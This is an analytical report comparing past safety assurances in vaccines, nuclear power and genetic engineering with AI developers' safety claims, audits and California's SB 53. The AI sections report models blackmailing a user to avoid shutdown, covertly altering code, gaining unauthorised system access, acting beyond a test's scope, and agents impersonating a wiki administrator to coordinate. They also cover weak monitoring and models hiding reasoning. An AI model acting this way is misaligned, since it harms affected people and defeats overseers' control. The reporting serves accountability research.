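*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted between December 2022 and February 2023, of 763 Germans who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. When asked how politicians' and scientists' communication had affected their opinion of vaccines in general, 34.7% said they had become more sceptical, 11.8% said they had become more open-minded, and 53.5% said their opinion had not changed.

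Among those who had become more sceptical, 91% had found the communication incomprehensible, compared with 26% of those who had become more open-minded. The most common main complaint was that politicians' and scientists' claims had not matched reality. Almost as many cited the claim that the vaccines were 90% effective, when they had seen many vaccinated people catch Covid. That figure came from trials against earlier forms of the virus, so some of these people were probably reacting to a claim that had become outdated rather than a premature one.

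The survey took place only once and relied on people's memories of how their opinions had changed. A person who distrusted vaccines for other reasons might later blame the officials. Since everyone in the sample was hesitant, the survey also left out people whom the same messages had persuaded, so the 34.7% cannot be applied to the general public.

Wegwarth and colleagues also asked which of four messages about a vaccine was the most trustworthy. The most transparent message, which gave both benefits and harms as absolute numbers, was chosen by 28.3%, and 29.0% chose one that said only that the vaccine was 90% effective. Officials who wanted to be trusted right away would have had little reason to mention the harms.

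### Japan's nuclear safety myth

For decades, Japan's power companies and their regulators told people living near nuclear plants that a severe accident was practically impossible. Critics later called this the safety myth. These assurances made it hard for the companies and regulators to improve safety, because improvements would have implied that the reactors were not already safe. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). A tsunami then flooded nearly all the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

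Japan's parliament set up an independent commission on the Fukushima nuclear accident under the scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which held over 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made. It found that regulators were so committed to the idea that the plants were safe that they were reluctant to introduce new rules. They had told the power companies not to worry about a long loss of all electricity, then asked the companies to write the justification for this decision.

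TEPCO resisted new rules because, according to the commission, it feared they would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. If TEPCO admitted that a plant needed better protection, residents suing to close the plant could argue that it had been unsafe all along.

TEPCO's reform task force confirmed much of this in October 2012. It admitted that the company had avoided stronger measures against severe accidents partly because they might alarm local people, encourage the anti-nuclear movement and force reactors to shut down. It also said that TEPCO could have reduced the damage by adopting measures already used in the United States and Europe.

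The same worry affected emergency drills. In 2010, Niigata Prefecture wanted to practise for a nuclear accident caused by an earthquake, three years after an earthquake had damaged the large nuclear plant there. The national regulator advised that such a drill would cause unnecessary anxiety and misunderstanding, so the prefecture practised for heavy snow instead. Yoichi Funabashi and Koichi Kitazawa, who led a private investigation, described the case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

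The evidence here is much more direct than for thalidomide or Cruise, because both the inquiry and the company identified the earlier assurances as a reason for not acting. There is still reason for caution, because TEPCO wanted permission to restart its other reactors and had an interest in seeming to have learned its lesson. It could also share the responsibility by blaming a myth that the whole country had believed. Only four months earlier, its own accident report had instead emphasised that the tsunami was larger than anyone had expected.

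TEPCO also had other motives. In 2008 it calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site, far higher than the plant could withstand. Executives asked outside engineers to study the method further, and the company did not give the regulator the result until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster. Protection would have been expensive, and some experts doubted the forecast behind the calculation. People disagree about how clear the warning was, even though the documents are available. In 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on the grounds that they could not have foreseen the tsunami.

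Other plants did better under the same regulators and public assurances. Tohoku Electric built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above sea level, and it survived the 2011 tsunami, which was about 13 metres high there. The company chose that height before the plant opened, so the case shows little about whether assurances discourage later upgrades. The Tokai plant is a better test. Its owner raised the wall protecting its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. The work was almost finished when the tsunami struck in March 2011, and two of the three emergency generators kept running. The safety myth therefore made upgrades harder, but they were still possible, especially when someone outside the company had published the reason for them.

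Japan's rules became much stricter after the Fukushima accident. In 2012 it replaced the regulator, which had belonged to the ministry promoting nuclear power, and made protection against severe accidents compulsory for old reactors as well as new ones. No Japanese reactor ran from September 2013 to August 2015. An accident that severe would probably have led to new rules whatever the companies had said before it, but the inquiry's findings about the old regulator explain why parliament wanted an independent one.

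### Recombinant DNA

The scientists who first combined DNA from different species took the opposite approach. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They were particularly worried about putting genes for antibiotic resistance, toxins or tumour viruses into bacteria that might escape and multiply. They had no evidence that such bacteria would make anyone ill, and said the danger was only potential.

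About 140 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous should wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, with four levels of laboratory containment. Scientists could also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

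Researchers then tested the feared risks. Infectious disease specialists met in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous epidemic germ. In experiments published in 1979, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

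Starting with precautions made it easier for Berg and his colleagues to be candid later. They could relax the precautions when the news was good, and nobody had to admit to having misled the public. In Japan, the companies could make their plants safer only by implying that their earlier assurances had been wrong. But the scientists also had much less to lose in 1974 than TEPCO did, with no expensive plants to protect and almost no products to sell. Their caution may therefore have been more a result of their situation than a cause of their later honesty.

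Scientists' caution about recombinant DNA also had political drawbacks. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by plans for a new laboratory at Harvard, halted the riskier kinds of research for several months. The following year, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the field. Many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. The NIH rules probably helped the opponents by making a law seem less necessary, so even a cautious public statement can help prevent legislation.

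Critics object that Asilomar dealt with only some of the risks. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and paid little attention to the deliberate release of modified organisms. Omitting weapons looks particularly serious now, because the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme to develop them using genetic engineering. Nearly all the participants were scientists, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they had been making public policy in private. Later critics, including Sheila Jasanoff and colleagues in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), argued that the meeting let scientists decide which risks counted.

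In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright also disputes that evidence alone led to the weaker rules. She argues that commercial pressure and the wish to avoid legislation mattered a great deal, and that scientists reached reassuring conclusions before doing many of the relevant experiments. If she is right, some of the later safety claims were premature, although the laboratory work has since had a good record.

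Early caution also did not keep everyone candid afterwards. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH, whose oversight of the field went back to Asilomar, then found that researchers using the same type of virus had failed to promptly report 652 of 691 serious adverse events to it. Unlike most of the people at Asilomar, these researchers had companies, careers and patients' hopes at stake.

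### The cost of false alarms

James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it and considered the alarm a waste of time. The rules did cause some inconvenience. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to try to clone the human insulin gene because it had no laboratory at home that was secure enough. But insulin made with recombinant DNA was on sale in the United States within eight years of Asilomar, so the delay cannot have been very long.

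Some false alarms have been more harmful. Hansen and Tickner confirmed four false alarms in their review for the European Environment Agency: the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. The harm was mostly economic, but the swine flu scare also led to deaths. The government vaccinated over 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused a rare form of paralysis in roughly one of every 100,000. Officials had exaggerated the risk of an epidemic and given the public too much reassurance about the vaccine.

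Some of the most harmful false alarms never led to regulation, so Hansen and Tickner did not count them. They classify the supposed link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, as an unregulated alarm. Governments never restricted the vaccine over it, but MMR coverage in England fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Counting the effects of alarms on public behaviour would make excessive caution look more harmful.

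Hansen and Tickner say that to judge whether a particular rule was worthwhile, analysts must also consider what people used instead. Saccharin carried a cancer warning in the United States for over 20 years because it caused tumours in rats, though by a process that does not occur in humans. The warning may have pushed some people towards sugar, but it also encouraged companies to look for other sweeteners.

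Overconfident claims can lead to excessive caution later. After Fukushima, Japan replaced its idle reactors with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated that the higher prices led people to use less heating, and that this caused more deaths in cold weather than the accident did. The estimate depends on separating the effect of prices from other changes after the disaster. If it is roughly right, restoring trust in the reactors sooner would have saved many lives, but few Japanese people were willing to accept new assurances after decades of false ones.

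### Claims, severity and concealment

In the cases with good evidence, the most confident developers also tended to have the worst failures or withhold the most information.

| Case | Early message | Harm | Handling of bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese nuclear power | A severe accident practically cannot happen | Three meltdowns and mass evacuation | TEPCO withheld a high tsunami estimate for about three years |
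| Cruise | Safer than human drivers | One severe injury | Cruise did not tell most officials about the dragging |
| Dengvaxia | Safe and effective | Higher risk for children who had never had dengue | Sanofi announced it, though critics said too late |
| RotaShield | Label listed a possible bowel problem | About 1 case per 10,000 infants | Officials suspended the vaccine within a year |
| Recombinant DNA | Risks unknown, so some experiments should wait | None known from the early research | Scientists raised the concern themselves |

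No cautious developer in the table had a disaster on the scale of Fukushima, and no confident one reported a serious failure immediately, so it is impossible to say how much of the anger at TEPCO was due to its assurances, the meltdowns or the withheld estimate. Researchers also studied Japan's assurances closely because of the accident. Other countries' nuclear industries may have made similar promises without anyone investigating how they affected drills and upgrades.

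Finding more cases with similar accidents would help researchers account for the severity of the failure. Concealment is harder to account for, because a premature claim may be one of its causes. If a claim leads a company to hide a fault and the public is furious when it finds out, comparing only equally open companies would leave out this part of the damage and understate the harm the claim did. But ignoring differences in openness would overstate that harm whenever a company hid the fault simply to protect its sales.

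## Audits of what AI developers now say about safety

Frontier AI developers publish far more about the dangers of their products than Grünenthal or TEPCO did, so outsiders can compare the developers' safety claims with the evidence without waiting for a disaster or lawsuit to expose internal documents.

### What developers claimed in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. It covers the models the company had by 15 July and three main dangers: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), the automation of AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. It includes claims about what the models cannot do, and about safeguards and monitoring.

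Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic hedged its claims about safeguards. It thought they were likely to prevent a catastrophe caused by misalignment that it knew about or that appeared only in certain situations. It considered them only "somewhat likely" to prevent one caused by general misalignment that nobody knew about. The safeguards include isolated test environments, security for the files that contain the models, and software that blocks dangerous actions.

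Governments do not always accept such assurances. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days, citing national security. The order does not show that the safeguards had failed.

Much of the monitoring Anthropic describes happens after the fact, when automated systems review records of what its models did. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses of its products that it has disrupted, but these reports can't show how many it missed.

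Developers' promises to stop development have become conditional. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI said they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But each wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None promised to stop first or defined what would trigger a pause.

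### The change in 2025 on biological weapons

Until May 2025, the leading developers said their models did not have dangerous biological capabilities. By August, four of them had stopped relying on that claim. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In July, OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way. In August, Google reported that one of its models had reached an early warning level, and xAI described new filters for dangerous biology questions.

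Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AISafetyClaims.org, had already argued that the published tests did not support the earlier claims. Google had published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without saying how human experts did or what score would have counted as dangerous. OpenAI's models had beaten experts on some of its tests, but the company did not explain why the models were still safe or what result would change its mind. He also thought the companies had not tried hard enough to get the best performance out of their models, so the models could have been more capable than their scores showed.

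In April 2025, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered about 44% of a set of difficult questions on practical virology. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities.

None of this proves that the models were dangerous. Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and manual skill, so a model could do very well on written questions and still be of little use to a novice. But a company that claims its model can't help someone make a weapon has to show this, and a high score on a test of relevant knowledge makes that harder. The developers may also have had better evidence that they did not publish. If so, their claims were poorly documented but not premature, and an outsider could not have told the difference.

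Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 produced evidence of risk that was harder to dismiss than earlier evidence. Anthropic asked volunteers to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Volunteers with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic did not consider this proof of serious danger, but it no longer claimed that the model was safe without extra protection.

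The companies treated their models as dangerous until they could show otherwise, thereby accepting a burden of proof like the one the 1938 Act had put on American drug companies. But they accepted it voluntarily and still judged for themselves whether they had met it. They also now had to show that their safeguards worked, which tests of biological knowledge do not measure.

### What the safety documents commit companies to

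*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 75 safety documents from three chatbot companies using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language gives some people authority and responsibility. It found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, their users and governments without making clear who would answer for a failure. The companies relied on internal committees, called for regulation selectively, and described risks as wide-ranging and urgent. The paper concluded that this made the companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

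A different reader might find some of the same language reasonable, since users and governments share responsibility for how people use AI. De and colleagues did not test how the documents affect their readers. Their interpretation is consistent with industry pre-empting regulation, but doesn't show that this has happened.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework by whether they demanded, requested, encouraged or merely allowed an action. They then compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk drawn from academic research. The framework requested tests for some of the risks in three categories and did not demand any tests.

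Coggins and colleagues say the framework demands nothing partly because it is only a PDF file. That is true of every voluntary policy, so this result is less damning than it sounds. Their more informative finding is that OpenAI's chief executive can reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group, or decide without consulting it. The Future of Life Institute was still asking OpenAI to remove this power in July 2026.

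A committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee would be independent and that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on the board, would chair it. Coggins and colleagues later wrote that the chief executive co-leads the committee, which would make its oversight almost worthless. Given the announcement, the board seems to be a stronger check than they suggest, although the chief executive has the power to make the decisions it reviews.

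Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic did best with 34%, Cohere did worst with 8%, and the median was 18%. They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

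| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding who is responsible | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

At least one company has already made each commitment in the third column, which is a good answer to competitors that call the standard unrealistic. The largest gap is in assigning responsibility, which requires no scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

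Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, and said that they "may consider" pausing or would act "as appropriate". It is very hard to tell whether a company has broken such a promise. As discussed in the theory section, a precise claim could make a company more careful because outsiders could check it. Few of these commitments are precise enough to have that effect.

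Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, and warn that these may not match what the companies do. A company could have excellent practices and a vague framework, or the reverse. The researchers also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The nuclear power and aviation industries had decades of accidents to learn from before they developed the practices these criteria are based on.

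### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, looks beyond the frameworks. For its Summer 2026 index, staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent nine companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. These are the overall grades and four of the six:

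| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | D− |
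| Mistral | F | F | F | F | D− |

"Existential safety" means being prepared to control future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Every company got a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety. This gap is unsurprising, because companies can publish documents much more quickly than they can work out how to control such systems. A company's openness is therefore a poor guide to how well it could handle the danger.

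The reviewers thought that reassuring public statements about safety by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

The grades depend on the quality of the public record. The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so the index could not detect a company that lied convincingly. Reviewers chose how to weigh the indicators, and the institute publishes only the average grades, which hide any disagreement. The indicators also reflect the institute's views. One is whether a company completed the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled. A reviewer who objected to that statement might grade the same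 evidence differently.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has seen some of what companies leave out of their public reports. Its reviews of Anthropic began in October 2025. That month, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic had shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which came out the same day.

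Later reviews led to changes. METR (2026) reviewed the February version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic sent METR a revised version before the review came out in March. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report from February had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automating AI research was "very low". METR expected Anthropic to revise that report too.

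In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it said the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. None of the confident developers in the earlier histories did anything like this before an accident or a damaging study.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the new rating for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk had there been one.

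The reason for the rating matters as much as the rating itself, because a conclusion based on limited capabilities stops holding as models improve. If the conclusion had rested mainly on safeguards, Anthropic could have hoped to apply it to its next model. Because it rested mainly on limited capabilities, the next model could be much more dangerous even if the company is just as careful.

Anthropic's argument against hidden misalignment shows how difficult it is to rule out. The company considered it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, general misalignment that nobody knew about. It based this on four arguments, which drew on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately set up bad training, a review of how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each argument concluded only that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat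 unlikely".

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 50%, and each argument cuts the odds to a third. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance to about 1%. But if they all depend on the models behaving the same way in tests as in real use, they could count as little more than one argument, which would reduce it only to 25%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

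Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public who read all 186 pages would therefore have formed too favourable an impression, even if every sentence was true.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped METR from publishing it. It did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change after it heard the company's comments. But a right of veto can make reviewers more cautious even if nobody uses it, and the public might never hear about a review that a company blocked.

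METR had much better access for its next assessment. In November, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of a claim by Anthropic. In public, the company said that AI was not yet accelerating its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

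Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but left out the uncertainty. This made it stronger than the evidence and therefore a premature claim, though a mild one. The omission is hard to excuse as simplification, because it mattered whether the figure was above or below two, and "probably just under two, but possibly over" would have been nearly as short.

Anthropic gets more of this criticism than its competitors partly because it publishes more for people to criticise. Zuckerberg complained in 2021 that companies which studied harm were criticised more than those that didn't, and AI developers have the same incentive to publish less. Assessing several companies together reduces the problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.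 They gave METR access to internal models and unpublished information. xAI, the American developer with the lowest index grade, did not take part and so avoided this scrutiny.

Even a reviewer with full access needs a claim definite enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute. For example, they report good scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just better at those tests.

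### Backsliding or honest correction?

Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned theirs. Its reviewers complained that a "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks in general.

Developers usually cited competition as the reason they might relax safety measures or not adopt them. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones, and that its decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did.

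This argument has some merit. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the danger may be almost as great as before, and the careful company will have lost its influence. But if every company reasons this way, they can all relax their standards together, a concern Stelling and colleagues raised about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

Companies have changed other commitments for different reasons. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2025, saying that its other policies would address it. About a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The timing looks bad because the standard was about to apply for the first time, but admitting that a standard is out of reach is better than pretending to meet it. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and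 Meta gradually dropped their bans on military uses of their models.

Whether a revision is backsliding depends largely on what the company has learned since making the promise. If new tests show that a danger is smaller than it seemed, a company should relax its precautions, as the NIH did with recombinant DNA. Having competitors doesn't justify a revision in the same way, because Anthropic and OpenAI already had plenty of them in 2023. They may not have foreseen how intense the competition would become, but they could have made their promises conditional from the start. Even if they meant their unconditional promises, they didn't have grounds for making them that strong.

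It helps when companies explain changes to their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat without a log of the changes. Anthropic announced its change and gave a reason, so people could argue with it.

The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore its promise to pause. This would be an improvement if the company then kept the promise. But if Anthropic would continue anyway when a rival was close behind, restoring the promise would falsely reassure the public. In that case the weaker version is more honest, and the problem is what the company intends to do. If critics punish Anthropic more for revising the promise than for being unwilling to pause, other companies will learn to leave their old promises in place and ignore them.

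Some developers have instead expanded their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and Meta added provisions on losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute notes that these fuller frameworks appeared as American and European legal deadlines approached, so legal pressure may partly explain them.

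Companies have also slowed training without promising to. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said in 2026 that they had slowed part of their models' training to improve safety, after a series of incidents. These slowdowns are better evidence of how the companies respond to danger than the wording of a framework, although the incidents were already public and both companies were under pressure to act.

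### Warnings, failed tests and incidents

AI developers disclose many things that Grünenthal, Distillers and TEPCO would probably have kept secret. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which published the work on its website. It followed a study in which models, including Anthropic's, blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Schering, by contrast, decided to ignore scientific evidence about Duogynon unless health authorities pressured the company.

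Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four real cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment had accidentally been connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July.

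That search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million more closely, and found no other case as serious. It published the correction on 9 September and says it notified everyone affected. The outside review therefore helped uncover an incident the reviewer wasn't looking for, because Anthropic had to put its records in order.

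The larger scan found the four known incidents again, which makes a clean result more meaningful. But with only four incidents to find, a scan that caught half of such incidents would still find them all about 6% of the time. The check therefore rules out a very poor scan but doesn't show that this one found nearly everything.

Anthropic's August risk report also revealed alarming facts, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing them voluntarily. For example, some agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions, and Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. The company had also let its grading affect the models' written reasoning, which could teach them to hide what they are doing. Cruise, by contrast, left a single embarrassing fact out of two reports that it was legally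 required to file.

Sometimes an outsider discloses a problem before the developer does. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken actions outside the scope of a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that this happened in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that protect Anthropic's public models were switched off. Anthropic could hardly have kept the incident quiet, but it did investigate its own model in detail afterwards.

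OpenAI seems to have been slower to disclose another case. Moody (2026) describes how its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to coordinate on tasks. In May they began impersonating one of the site's administrators, using a nearly identical username that contained a Cyrillic letter. The public learned of this in September, but OpenAI had apparently known for months. By then, people already knew that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, so the company had one more reason to expect an angry reaction.

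These developers' candour is therefore uneven, and outsiders cannot tell what share of incidents they disclose. The incidents they have disclosed mostly did limited damage, and no AI developer in these examples has had to decide whether to disclose a fault that could end its business. Merck also published its trial results on Vioxx, but it chose the most favourable interpretation of them until the evidence forced it to stop.

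### Warnings as marketing

Some critics think that warnings about AI are a form of advertising, because a company that says its model is dangerously good at finding security flaws is also telling customers how capable the model is. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, sometimes for less than $50 per run. A security firm might see those results as a warning, a reason to buy access to the model, or both.

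De and colleagues make this criticism more broadly, arguing that if the danger is urgent and highly technical, the companies that understand it best seem to be the natural choice to manage it. They cite other scholars who argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, such as misinformation and discrimination. Companies can also use their warnings to influence the rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought an AI safety bill drafted by Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

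Companies also have a financial motive to disclose risks. Mowshowitz notes that by late October 2026 Anthropic had filed the documents required to sell shares to the public. A company that warns investors about a risk is harder to sue if the risk materialises, so some frank disclosures may be intended to limit legal liability.

Disclosures that embarrass a developer are much better evidence of candour than those that flatter it. A warning that a model is too powerful to release flatters the developer, so marketing could explain it. Marketing is a much weaker explanation when a developer admits that it connected a test to the internet by mistake, left agents unmonitored or failed to find an incident for seven months, because these admissions make the company look careless and might drive away careful customers.

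A warning can also be both self-serving and true. In the vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues, people lost less trust in a speaker who had admitted uncertainty before the bad news arrived. An AI developer that expects something to go wrong therefore has a reason to warn people in advance, which is to keep their trust, whether or not it intends to make its models safer.

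## Law on AI safety statements and the case against OpenAI

METR can criticise a company for exaggerating a safety claim, but it can't fine the company. California's attorney general can, under SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026. In November he sued OpenAI over its safety assurances, but under older and broader laws.

### What SB 53 forbids

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they are following it. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

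The ban covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. A developer that falsely called its chatbot safe for teenagers would not break this law, even if the chatbot harmed thousands of them in separate incidents.

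SB 53's ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere belief is not enough. A company that had never tested whether its model could help make a biological weapon would struggle to show that it was reasonable to say the model could not. The FTC similarly requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims, but SB 53 applies only if a statement was false or misleading. An untested claim that turned out to be true might therefore not violate SB 53, unless the developer had misled people about its evidence.

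A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can sue. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year, so the maximum fine would equal about 26 minutes of revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine for them.

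### How the bill lost some of its force

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 was already much narrower, and lawmakers then narrowed it further to answer its opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes, including these:

| Provision | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
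| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Reasonable statements made in good faith | No exemption | Exempt |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Reportable incidents | Included more cases without actual harm | Mostly cases with actual harm |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

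The good-faith exemption seems fair, because without it a company could be fined for a statement that had strong evidence behind it but turned out to be false. The loss of audits matters more for safety claims, because the attorney general can punish a false statement only after learning that it is false, and an auditor would have been well placed to notice.

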